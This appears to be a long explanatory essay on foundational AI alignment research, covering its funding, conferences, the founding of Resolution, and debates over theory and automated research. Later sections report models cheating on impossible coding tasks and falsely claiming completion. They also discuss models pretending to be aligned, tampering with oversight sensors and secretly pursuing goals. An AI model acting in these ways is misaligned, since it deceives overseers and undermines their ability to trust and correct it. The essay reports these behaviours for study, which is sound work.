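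*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) argues that tests on artificial sequences do not establish how models handle natural language. A transformer that can track beliefs in a toy language may not do so in English, and nobody can write English down as a hidden-state process to check whether it does. The same objection applies to tests that use sequences of letters in a prompt, even with a real language model.

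### What this means for safety

If the theory holds for ordinary text, researchers could calculate what a model should represent before looking inside it. That would improve on methods that extract features first and ask people to label them afterwards. Balcells and colleagues found that their models' internal activity often supported better predictions than the models gave, which is one reason to examine a system's internals as well as its answers.

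A network trained on text from many sources must infer which source its input comes from. In one experiment, the sources were 29 coins with different biases. When a network was given flips of the fair coin, its predictions got worse at first, because a short run of heads looks like a biased coin, and then improved. Simplex thinks personas may work the same way, with each prompt shifting a model's beliefs about which kind of character is speaking. Safety researchers would like to measure such a shift, but characters are much more complex than coins.

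These experiments also don't show what a model is trying to achieve, because a belief about who is speaking is not a goal. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) moves closer to agents by extending the theory to systems whose beliefs depend on their own actions as well as their observations. A reader of Simplex's progress report asked whether such basic work might help AI capabilities more than safety, which is a fair question about any theory of how networks predict well.

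The agenda's supporters include the Astera Institute and the UK AI Security Institute. Shallow Review's *Representation structure and geometry* estimates that 10 to 50 full-time equivalents work on the wider topic, which includes Simplex.

### Conferences and a journal

While PIBBSS looked outside the field, ILIAD gave theorists already in or near it a place to meet. Its first conference took place in Berkeley from 28 August to 3 September 2024. The organisers announced sessions on singular learning theory, agent foundations and computational mechanics, and offered free tickets. Participants could propose and lead their own sessions. About 120 people came, and the organisers later published nine workshop papers.

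The second conference, ODYSSEY, ran in Berkeley from 25 to 29 August 2025, with more than 100 people expected when it was announced. Garrabrant, Murfet, Shai, Jesse Hoogland and James Crutchfield, a leading figure in computational mechanics, were on the advance lists for both events. Meeting twice is useful for people from such different programmes, but the overlap also shows how small this community is.

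Iliad has since become a non-profit that runs other events. It and Principles of Intelligence offer a six-week residency in London for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science. The organizers select for technical skill and do not require a background in alignment.

The ILIAD organisers also wanted a journal, because they thought a conference followed by a journal had helped fields such as game theory to grow. The Alignment Journal is an attempt at one for foundational work that existing outlets serve badly. It pays reviewers, publishes their names by default when it accepts a paper, and has them summarise the work for readers. In 2026 it began inviting selected authors to submit, and submissions are due to open to everyone in October.

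Unlike the fellowships, the journal could have work judged by people who did not run the programme. It will suit some kinds of foundational research better than others, because reviewers can check a proof or an experiment more easily than a proposal for new concepts. When a reader asked whether the journal would accept very abstract philosophy, the editors said that they had discussed this a lot and that it was a big question.

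### Mature tools or loose analogies?

The best argument for bringing in outsiders is that they may already know the mathematics someone needs. Riechers and Murfet both brought existing theories, Riechers a theory of prediction and Murfet singular learning theory. Both theories led to claims about neural networks that experiments could have refuted.

Other projects borrowed less from the fellows' home fields. Matthew Lutz, who had studied the collective behaviour of army ants, spent his 2023 fellowship asking what unexpected abilities might emerge in groups of language models. This is a good question, but research on ants mostly helps to raise it, not answer it, and a group of language models need not behave like a colony. George Deane explored whether the "motivated inattention" behind some human delusions has a counterpart in AI. No one can test that analogy until motivated inattention has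 a definition that applies to machines. Another fellow did try to transfer tools from computational neuroscience, but learned that they do not carry over one-to-one and that some may be of no use for interpreting networks.

Ammann was not entirely happy with the research that her own programme, PIBBSS, produced in its first two years. She had seen many theoretical ideas that seemed compelling but led to nothing usable because no experiments guided them. PIBBSS responded by favouring theory that can be tested on current AI systems.

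Ryan Kidd, who helps to run the mentoring programme MATS, gave PIBBSS $25,000 but worried that this change would go too far (*Why I funded PIBBSS*, 2024). He thought the field needed a home for "weird ideas" and that PIBBSS was the most reputable one. Another commenter, Adam Scholl, doubted that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon had relied on quick feedback from the systems of their day. Teixeira replied that Carnot and Shannon probably did benefit from the practical engineering around them, and that PIBBSS would still have admitted such researchers.

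Simplex's history partly supports each side. Crutchfield and others developed computational mechanics to study chaotic systems, and had proved its main results about optimal prediction by 2001, long before anyone could test them on a transformer. But researchers needed an experiment on a very small network to show that the theory was relevant to AI.

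## How far did the field shrink, and where did new money go?

Foundational alignment research became a smaller share of AI safety after 2023, but there is little evidence that fewer people did it or that they published less. Budgets stayed small until July 2026, when a new organisation, Resolution, announced a grant of up to $160 million. The maximum is about 1,300 times the publicly known funding that Kosoy's group received in 2023 and 2024 combined.

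The number of researchers, their publications, their funding and their share of the field can move in different directions. For example, a month after MIRI parted with its agent foundations team, the same people wanted to do the same research, but they had lost their salaries. They may even have published more, since they no longer worked under MIRI's habits of secrecy. The rest of AI safety was also growing, so the theorists' share of the field would have fallen even if MIRI had kept them all.

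### Researchers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 300 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. Non-technical work, such as governance, grew from about 100 to 500. A theory community that stayed the same size over that period would have lost half its share of technical work and almost two-thirds of its share of the whole field.

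The Shallow Review, which sorts technical AI safety into research agendas each year, gives estimates for some lines of work. The table lists them alongside the totals for the field. All figures are FTEs except those in the last row.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All technical AI safety | 300 | | | 600 |
| All non-technical AI safety | 100 | | | 500 |
| Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda | | 2 | 3 | 3 |
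| Natural abstractions | | 2? | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Timaeus (2025: all developmental interpretability) | | 10 | 10+? | 10–50 |
| Post-training alignment | | about 1,000 | 1,000+ | 500+ |
| Links in the survey | | about 200 | about 300 | about 800 |

Kosoy's agenda has the most definite figures, and it grew by one person. The later estimates for natural abstractions are too broad to show a trend, because they fit both a rise from two people to ten and a fall from two to one.

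The row for post-training alignment shows how rough these numbers are. This is the work AI companies do to adjust a model's behaviour after its main training. The companies almost certainly did not halve these teams in 2025, so the drop from 1,000 to 500 must come from a different way of guessing. The two surveys also cannot be counting the same field, since one counts 600 people in all of technical safety and the other more than 500 in post-training alone. Many employees who tune commercial models do not consider themselves safety researchers, and including or excluding them changes the total far more than any change in theoretical research.

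The 2025 estimates for the theory agendas add up to between 14 and 73 FTEs. This total leaves out agent foundations, which has no estimate, and may count some people twice, because the same person can appear under several agendas in the survey. The ranges are so wide that the number of theory researchers could have halved or doubled since 2023 without changing them.

Individual entries depend on who happens to correct them. Dovetail's entry for 2024 first gave a range of one to ten FTEs, and the survey's editors changed it after Altair commented that the average over the year had been two. MIRI had been the best-known organisation in the field, but *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) classifies it as a governance organisation, which puts it outside the survey's scope, and gives no estimate for the small amount of alignment research that continued there.

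Career advice to newcomers is better evidence of a shift away from theory. In 2024 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours ranked governance research first among its recommended careers, replacing technical safety, which had held that place for four years. The estimated fivefold rise in non-technical staff is consistent with this. At the survey's rough growth rate of 20 per cent a year, 600 technical researchers would become about 720 in 2026, but this extrapolation doesn't show how many of them do theory.

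### Publications

For 2025, Shallow Review lists 65 outputs under nine theory agendas. Three agendas have ten each: agent foundations, natural abstractions, and work that uses formal models to predict how very capable AI would behave, for example whether it would seek power. Corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that lets people correct it, has nine. The learning-theoretic agenda has six, and tiling agents has four.

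The survey contains about 800 links, so theory makes up roughly 8 per cent of it. Evaluations of AI systems account for 183 entries, and methods of looking inside a model account for 202. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find out how it fails, has 57 entries, almost as many as all nine theory agendas combined.

The 8 per cent excludes singular learning theory and Simplex's work on belief states, because the survey files both under interpretability. The two headings that contain them list 27 outputs in total, some by unrelated groups. Counting all 27 as theory would raise the share to about 12 per cent.

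No equivalent count exists for earlier years, but four theory agendas appear under nearly the same names in 2024 and 2025, so their lists can be compared.

| Agenda | Outputs listed in 2024 | Outputs listed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 5 | 6 |
| Natural abstractions | 3 | 10 |
| Heuristic explanations | 5 | 5 |
| Behaviour alignment theory | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 31 |

The four agendas' outputs nearly doubled while the survey as a whole grew by a factor of about 2.7, so their share of the survey fell from about 5 per cent to about 4 per cent. This is consistent with theory growing more slowly than the rest of the field.

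The comparison is less reliable because the survey's editors searched more widely for the 2025 edition. They explain in *Methodology* that this edition is longer partly because they "looked harder". For the first time they collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract. They also went through all the posts on the Alignment Forum, where much foundational work first appears, and all the papers of about 120 safety researchers. A wider search picks up papers of the kind that the previous year's search missed. It probably also adds more experimental papers than theoretical ones, since most academics use "alignment" to mean experiments on language models. The wider search may therefore explain part of both the doubling in theoretical work and the fall in its share.

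The editors also changed the survey's categories. In 2024 they had separate entries for groups such as Dovetail and Timaeus. In 2025 they organised the survey more by type of solution, so Dovetail's members appear under agent foundations, alongside Demski and Eisenstat. A reader who compared only the headings might conclude that Dovetail had closed and that agent foundations had come back.

The editors also spent little time on each entry, about an hour in 2024 and about two hours in 2025, and they are not specialists in most of the subjects. They used language models to sort more than 3,000 candidate links before reviewing the selection by hand. Some errors still got through. AE Studio, a consultancy with an alignment research team, complained that its three listed outputs had correct links but titles that did not belong to any real papers.

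Counts of papers miss more foundational research than most other kinds. The editors admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems someone can already write a paper on. A theorist who spends a year finding out that a definition does not work may publish nothing, while an experimental team can report a negative result within weeks. MIRI's secret programme of 2017 to 2020 took up most of the organisation's effort but would have added almost nothing to a count of papers. More papers after 2024 may therefore reflect more openness rather than more research.

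### Money before 2026

Foundational research was most clearly behind in funding. The 2024 survey collected the grants that each group or its funders announced in 2023 and 2024.

| Group or agenda | FTEs in 2024 | Announced funding, 2023–4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dovetail | 2 | $60,000 |
| Simplex | 1–10 | $74,000 |
| Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | $123,000 |
| Timaeus | 10+? | $700,050 |
| ARC Theory | 1–10 | $1.7 million |
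| Natural abstractions | 1–10 | no figure |

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Its theorists are looking for a mathematical account of "heuristic arguments", explanations of a neural network that are less strict than proofs but good enough to predict when an unusual input would make it misbehave. The survey lists EA Funds, a charitable grant-maker, as a supporter of Wentworth's natural abstractions agenda but doesn't give an amount.

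Very little of the money for technical safety went to the groups in the table. Their five known sums add up to about $2.7 million. Over the same period, Redwood Research received $6.4 million for an agenda with nine full-time-equivalent staff. Redwood designs safeguards meant to work even if an AI system is trying to get around them. In 2024 alone, the US National Science Foundation and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy granted $18 million to academics who apply traditional safety engineering to AI.

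These sums are certainly incomplete. If Kosoy's $123,000 had been the group's only income, it would have come to about $25,000 per person per year. MIRI also supported the group, and regular support from an institution may not appear in a list of announced grants. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency also paid Kosoy, but for a different purpose, which was work on "guaranteed safe AI". That work aims for systems whose outputs come with a proof or numerical guarantee of safety.

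The former MIRI researchers had no such institution in the second half of 2024, and AFFINE's later grant of $79,000 was too small to support a team. Timaeus, by contrast, had $2.5 million for 2025 alone, nearly as much as all five groups in the table had announced for the previous two years. Researchers in singular learning theory could show funders experiments on real language models, which those working on the other theories mostly could not.

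The 2025 survey no longer includes funding, so it cannot show whether the smaller groups were also catching up.

### The Alignment Project

The first large new source of money was the British government. The Alignment Team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the Alignment Project, a grant programme whose former organisers put its size at £30 million. That is about $40 million at $1.33 to the pound, or fifteen times the total in the table above.

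Only part of the programme's money is for theory. AISI's *Learning Theory* describes one of the project's research areas, which is how the training process and a network's built-in tendencies affect its behaviour in new situations. The institute reasons that alignment can break down because learning fails. A model may do well on its training loss and still act unsafely elsewhere, perhaps because the inputs have changed, the reward did not capture what people wanted, or an attacker has found the worst possible prompt. If researchers could measure the causes of such failures, developers could use those causes to control the result. Timaeus was already trying to do something close to this with susceptibilities. Even if theory received only a tenth of the programme's money, that would be about $4 million, more than the five groups had announced in two years.

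AISI also did its own theoretical work on asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that, under stated assumptions, a training method becomes safe in the limit of enough data, computation or training. One method it studied is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. Researchers hope that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, even on questions the judge could not answer alone. The 2025 survey estimates that five to ten FTEs worked on asymptotic guarantees, lists four papers and names AISI as the only funder.

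The institute is also listed as a supporter of Simplex and of Kosoy's agenda. So by late 2025, a government body had become one of the main funders of a field that had depended almost entirely on a few charities and private donors.

### How Resolution began

In June 2026, researchers from AISI's Alignment Team and Timaeus started a non-profit called Sequent, which they soon renamed Resolution. Its seven founders include Geoffrey Irving and Daniel Murfet. Irving, AISI's chief scientist, had led teams at DeepMind and worked on debate. Murfet had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. The founders plan to base most staff in Berkeley, with others in London, Melbourne and elsewhere. They want the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

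Resolution wants to have good reasons, before anyone trains a superintelligence, to expect it to be safe. It thinks AI companies' methods work but give little insight into when they will fail. A company can observe that a model behaves well in training and in tests, but it also needs to know whether the model will behave well on long tasks in the outside world, where nobody can control the conditions. Resolution hopes to find such reasons partly through a better scientific understanding of deep learning and partly through asymptotic guarantees. It does not expect to prove guarantees for neural networks themselves, so it plans to prove them under simplifying assumptions about training and then bring actual practice as close to those assumptions as it can.

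The founders do not think any single approach is very likely to succeed. They argue for one large organisation on the grounds that partial successes in different areas can fill each other's gaps. Singular learning theory, for instance, might identify when in training a change of data most influences a model, but it cannot determine how the model ought to behave. Debate could supply that judgement, but only if ordinary training reaches the honest strategies that debate theory describes. Learning theory might be able to determine whether it does.

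Such exchanges have to be frequent to be very useful. If separate organisations share findings every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they have only about six chances to build on each other's results. A large organisation can also split the cost of security between its teams. The founders expect this to matter because Resolution wants to automate much of its research with AI companies' strongest models, which the companies may refuse to lend to outsiders who cannot keep them secure.

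Resolution has what it calls a federated structure, meant to keep some of the advantages of small groups. A handful of research directors choose their own topics, culture and hires, and report to Irving. The founders considered joining an AI company instead, which would have given them access to models and training data. They decided against it partly because urgent work on current products tends to crowd out everything else there. They also wanted to be free to raise the alarm if their research found only obstacles.

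### The largest grant

Resolution's founders had hoped to raise between $100 million and $150 million at first. In July 2026 it announced $108 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Another $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the research needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Pirate Wires (2026) quoted Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

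Resolution will spend the money on researchers, computing for small and medium-sized experiments, and heavy use of existing AI models. It plans no large training runs. Its salaries are well above what non-profits and universities normally pay, but they do not match the equity that employees of the leading AI companies receive.

Publicly known arrivals since the launch include George Wang, who came from Timaeus and co-wrote the September paper on reward models, and Gillen's agent foundations team of five. With the founders, that makes thirteen people, all of whom already worked on alignment.

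Resolution is growing, and its founders described two other theory organisations, ARC and Simplex, as "scaling up" too, though they gave no figures.

### Who gained

The base grant alone is about 40 times the funding the five groups announced for 2023 and 2024 together. Even spread over 80 people, it comes to $1.35 million each, compared with $30,000 in announced funding for each of Dovetail's two researchers. However, part of the grant will pay for computing power, and the money may have to last several years.

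Singular learning theory gained the most. Four of Resolution's seven founders came from Timaeus, and the theory is central to Resolution's plans. AISI's work on debate and asymptotic guarantees was one task among many at a government institute, and it has moved to an organisation built around it. The change in agent foundations is more surprising: two years after leaving MIRI, several of MIRI's former team members have a well-funded employer that also expects superintelligence soon.

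Kosoy and Wentworth have gained much less so far. Resolution's published list of promising areas includes agent foundations, heuristic arguments and computational mechanics, but does not mention infra-Bayesianism or natural latents by name. However, Gillen's team brought Eisenstat's condensation, a near relative of natural latents, to Resolution. The founders stress that the list is not final and depends on which directors join. They have also set aside a small part of the base grant for research outside Resolution and for services that the whole community uses. One per cent of the base grant would be $1.08 million, almost nine times Kosoy's announced total for two years, so even a small budget for outside grants could make a great difference to groups of this size.

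Experienced researchers who could help start a new organisation are scarce, and Resolution's founders worry that recruiting them may worsen the shortage and weaken other groups. A theory agenda with two or three members can end if one of them leaves for a better salary. The new organisation would then appear as growth in next year's headcount, even though the number of theorists had not changed. The grant adds to the pressure to recruit, because some of the conditional $52 million depends on successful hiring.

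Early-career researchers may also lose out. Resolution has no current plans to hire researchers who still need a lot of supervision, and the senior people it recruits might otherwise have supervised them elsewhere. The founders call this unwelcome, partly because they think automation will make new ideas more valuable, and these often come from younger researchers. They have asked for suggestions, such as positions similar to postdoctoral fellowships, and are talking to organisations that specialise in training. For now, programmes with much less money, such as AFFINE's seminar, do most of the training of new theorists.

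The new money is also concentrated. Coefficient is initially Resolution's only funder, so if it changed its mind, singular learning theory, debate and agent foundations would all be affected at once. In 2024 the agent foundations team lost its home because two people at MIRI had stopped believing in its work. Resolution's research directors have more independence than that team did, but they still depend on a single funder. The founders intend to find other funders once they have results to show, and they expect much more philanthropic money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. They have promised to argue for smaller organisations when they talk to funders.

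## Can theoretical work pay off in time?

Some theoretical work can probably pay off in time. AI systems now prove hard theorems in hours, so a precisely stated theoretical problem may no longer take years to solve. But in much foundational alignment research, the main difficulty is still finding the right definitions, and there is far less evidence that AI can speed that up.

### The case against theory

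Deep learning has succeeded mostly without theory. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay critical of Christiano's work on heuristic arguments, describes nearly all progress in the field as empirical, often the result of crude tricks and intuition. It expects alignment to progress the same way. Experimenters also have feedback that early theorists lacked. When MIRI took up agent foundations in 2013, nobody could test anything like the systems it worried about. Researchers can now train a model to deceive people, try to remove the deception and soon find out whether they succeeded.

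Theoretical alignment work has produced few practical results. Resolution's founders, who have strong reason to defend it, concede that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. The logical induction algorithm is ten years old and still too slow to be practical. The closest thing to a practical gain came when Wang and Murfet's group used singular learning theory to correct a reward model, but the model's overall accuracy barely changed. If superintelligence is only a few years away, a theory that needs another decade of work will come too late.

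This is a good reason not to rely on theory for new methods, but a weaker reason not to use it to judge whether existing methods will keep working.

### The case for knowing in advance

Researchers can only experiment on systems that exist. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that they can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than humans. These models often write out their bad intentions while reasoning, or deceive people in obvious ways. A method that works because misbehaviour is easy to spot may fail on models that hide it better.

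Running more tests of the same kind does not solve this. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), a talk by Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, the worry is about two models that behave identically in training and differently afterwards, because one is aligned and the other is pretending. If $T$ is a test that both would pass, then

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{passes } T)}{P(\text{pretending} \mid \text{passes } T)} = \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pretending})}.$$

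Passing the test leaves the odds exactly where they were, and so does passing a thousand more like it.

Other sciences can tolerate undetected mistakes because later work corrects them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. The mistake did little harm. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on later work to correct their mistakes, because a developer who wrongly believes a powerful system is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

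So developers need some reason for confidence besides a record of good behaviour. That reason may not come from theorists. Looking inside a model may also distinguish an honest model from one that is pretending, and there is a gap between a theorem's assumptions and the real system. Resolution accepts that its theories will be toy models and that experiments could add confidence even after a formal proof.

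### Do researchers avoid the hard problems?

John Wentworth, who developed the natural abstraction hypothesis, thinks most of the field has stopped looking for such reasons. His postmortem, *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024), compares alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth had hoped the field would agree on how to approach its central problems and then progress much faster. By December 2024 he considered that hope "basically dead".

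His main explanation is selection. Suppose one newcomer works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people cannot check. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Another newcomer works on debate and soon has small, tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. They can easily see his progress, but they can hardly measure whether it matters for human survival. In time, most of the field works on problems that yield results quickly.

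Wentworth also thinks that individual researchers flinch from hard problems. A researcher may notice that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and wonder whether any solution could work without reliable ones. She sees nowhere to start, returns to an easier problem, and then justifies this, for example by saying that her work will help with near-term AI, which will then solve the rest. Wentworth wants to recruit people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, who can borrow tools from other subjects, and to let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. He saw the first ILIAD conference as a small example of this.

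The selection argument explains why visible progress is poor evidence that a problem matters. It can't show that the popular problems are the wrong ones, and Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problems could be the right ones. He assumes they mostly aren't and refers readers to earlier essays for the arguments.

Leo Gao, a machine-learning researcher, answered in the discussion of Wentworth's post that critics had once said the same about AI itself, because they thought neural networks were learning the surface of language and missing its essence. When GPT-2 appeared, nobody knew whether its ability to write short articles was a step towards general intelligence or just an amusement, and it turned out to be a step. Wentworth replied that alignment work has to be general enough to stay useful after the rest of the problem has changed, and that most prosaic work is not. He made an exception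 for interpretability, which he thought might be on track if the world had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

A critic gave a better reply, pointing out that theorists disagree about what the hard problems are. Each list of "core hard problems" is different, so most theorists must be wrong about some of them. Wentworth's advice to face the hard problems therefore works only for people who have identified them correctly. Someone who hasn't can refuse to be distracted and still spend years on an irrelevant problem or a doomed approach. The critic guessed that this had wasted as much effort as choosing problems because they are easy.

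Another critic called agent foundations a "castle in the clouds" and thought the community's biggest mistake was waiting so long to experiment on real models. The critic also objected that theorists sometimes assume unlimited computing power or a sharp boundary between an agent and the world. Defenders answered that taking a model to an infinite limit is standard throughout science. They added that agent foundations researchers had tried to do without the boundary, while machine-learning researchers took it for granted.

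Wentworth's claims about who enters the field have less support. He blamed university clubs for recruiting too many ordinary undergraduates, but MATS reports that undergraduates made up only about a fifth of its recent participants. His forecast that the pattern would continue also looks less certain since Resolution's grant. Some commenters proposed writing up failures as an easier remedy than recruiting physicists. If newcomers who made no progress published what they had learned, others could build on it, and funders would have work to evaluate.

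### Steam engines before thermodynamics

Hoogland defends theory by comparing AI to early steam engines, which engineers improved by tinkering, without understanding heat. In 1817 a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended safety valves, wrought iron instead of cast iron, and pressure tests before use. Over the following decades, physicists developed thermodynamics and then explained it by the motion of molecules. Hoogland thinks AI is at the tinkering stage, where guardrails are like safety valves and tests for dangerous capabilities are like pressure tests, and that it needs a theory of learning to go further.

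The story supports the other side at least as well. All three of the committee's recommendations came from practical experience, and trial, rules and inspection could make engines safer long before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, used the same example in 2017 to argue that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics.

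In Hoogland's own account, theory made engines safer but also gave engineers a reason to build more dangerous ones, because the gas laws showed that higher temperatures and pressures would get more work out of an engine. A theory of why networks learn could likewise help developers make them more capable.

The history of the steam engine doesn't show whether AI failures will resemble boiler explosions. Engineers could learn from the Norwich explosion because it was obvious, limited to one boat and followed by an inquiry. If the first serious failure of a superintelligent system is hidden or irreversible, the practical route won't work and Hoogland's conclusion holds.

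### Proofs as a filter

If AI systems can do most of the research, a programme that would take people decades might take a few years. Resolution's founders thought in 2026 that this was becoming possible, because coding agents had improved enough to run experiments and an AI model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane.

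They also think theory makes automation safer to use. An automated researcher can produce far more claims than people can check, so the problem is to separate real progress from apparent progress. They write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and a field with both theory and experiments has two ways to check those claims.

To illustrate how much this could help, suppose AI agents produce 100 claims, 10 of them true, and an experiment passes 90 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. That leaves 9 true and 18 false. If an attempt at proof then screens these with the same pass rates, and its mistakes are unrelated to the experiment's, about 8 true claims and 4 false ones remain. The share of true claims rises from 10 per cent to about 70.

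The benefit depends on the mistakes being unrelated. Suppose a theorist defines an honest model as one that always gives the answer its human trainers would approve. Someone might prove that a training method produces honest models in this sense, and an experiment might confirm it, although the models would repeat every mistake the trainers make. A proof can filter out faulty reasoning but not a faulty definition. If all 18 false claims rest on a bad definition like this one, they pass both filters, and only about 31 per cent of the surviving claims are true.

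Resolution knows this and suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. It plans to rely on experienced researchers to choose them while models do the proofs and experiments. It is not confident that automation will work in time.

### Errors that reviewers cannot see

Two of Resolution's co-founders, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, had earlier co-written the most detailed case against automated alignment research, a paper by Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. The paper examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next one is safe. The agents' work feeds into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if no agent is sabotaging the research.

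Proving a stated theorem is a "crisp" task because experts can agree on whether the proof is correct. Deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a superintelligence is a "fuzzy" task, and people are often bad at judging the answer. An AI trained on these flawed judgements will learn to produce research that looks right to people, so its remaining errors will mostly be ones that reviewers miss. The AI may also make mistakes no human would, such as naming a file so that the model under test can detect that it is being tested, or it may offer a correct argument that nobody can follow.

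Models already misreport their work when tasks are too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests from spring 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task 29 per cent of the time. People can usually catch this today, but they could not if checking the work were as hard as doing it.

Even correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a developer starts at 50 per cent that a new model is scheming, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 in 1,024, or a probability of about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is still a 20 per cent chance that this theory is false and the papers tell the developer nothing. The probability is then

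$$0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{1025} + 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.10,$$

which is about a hundred times higher. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it. AI agents that share weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions, and they can produce papers much faster than people can find the connections.

Debate, one of Resolution's main interests, does not yet solve this. It breaks a claim into a chain of deductive steps so that a judge can check one step, whereas a safety assessment combines many uncertain and related pieces of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing AI agents on research questions whose answers people know but the agents don't. They also want a better understanding, possibly from learning theory, of how training on one task carries over to another, so theorists would have more to do.

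It also suggests that automation may make the shortage of time worse. Developers can measure capabilities on a benchmark and try again, but they have no such direct measure of alignment. AI should therefore speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, and it could bring superintelligence forward by more than it brings the theory forward.

### What AI has done in mathematics

The best evidence about AI and theoretical research comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it solved or made progress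 on roughly 9 per cent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The old objection that theory is slow is now much weaker for clearly stated problems.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had broken an argument in one, and the other two depended on the faulty construction. None of the three came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. About 45 per cent of all the manuscripts did, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean.

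A computer can check that a proof establishes a statement, but someone still has to check that the statement is the intended one. In about 38 of 290 cases, the Lean code did not even state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not said that it did. For a paper on Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, the code proved an impressive corollary instead. Xena also gives an example of a statement that goes subtly wrong:

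$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n \quad \text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c \text{ and all } n \ge 3.$$

A version of Fermat's Last Theorem written in Lean is false if it doesn't exclude zero, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean would reject any proof of it. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If a definition of "safe" is too weak, it becomes easier to prove that a system is safe, and Lean will accept the proof.

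Mathematicians can often catch bad definitions by using them to prove a theorem they already know. The AI company Axiom produced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which was already an established theorem. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that no person is known to have carefully checked, according to Xena. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since wrong ones would probably have broken it. Alignment theorists have no established theorem about agents or goals to test their definitions against, but they do have lists of properties that a good definition should have, such as the seventeen that Garrabrant and colleagues collected for logical induction.

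### How much faster could theory go?

If AI speeds up only part of the work, the rest soon limits progress. Suppose a fraction $p$ of a research programme consists of proofs and experiments that AI makes $s$ times faster, while people choose the definitions at their old pace. The whole programme then goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

With $s = 100$, a 20-year programme takes a little over two years if $p = 0.9$, but still takes about ten if $p = 0.5$.

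This is probably too pessimistic, because proofs also help people choose definitions. A theorist usually abandons a definition after finding that it has an absurd consequence. If a model can find that consequence in an afternoon, the theorist can try many more definitions in a year. Researchers can also give models the precise questions they already have, such as whether an efficient version of Appel and Kosoy's algorithm exists. Altair's agent structure problem would benefit less at first, because nobody has settled what "agent structure" means for a neural network.

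Models seem worse at the judgement such questions need. Human researchers learn which theorems are worth proving through long experience and close mentorship, and Resolution's founders wrote that models certainly did not yet have as much of this knowledge as the best people. OpenAI's October release came after they wrote this, but it is weak evidence against them because the company had given the model its problems. Resolution hopes to record how experts choose their questions so that models can learn from them. It also plans to have models from different families check each other, which should catch some errors, though models trained on similar data may miss the same ones.

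AI can also produce proofs faster than people can understand them. Bowkis and colleagues warn that reviewers are more likely to miss mistakes when they have to check a lot of AI-written research quickly. Few people are qualified to review foundational alignment research, so a large increase in papers would be hard to handle.

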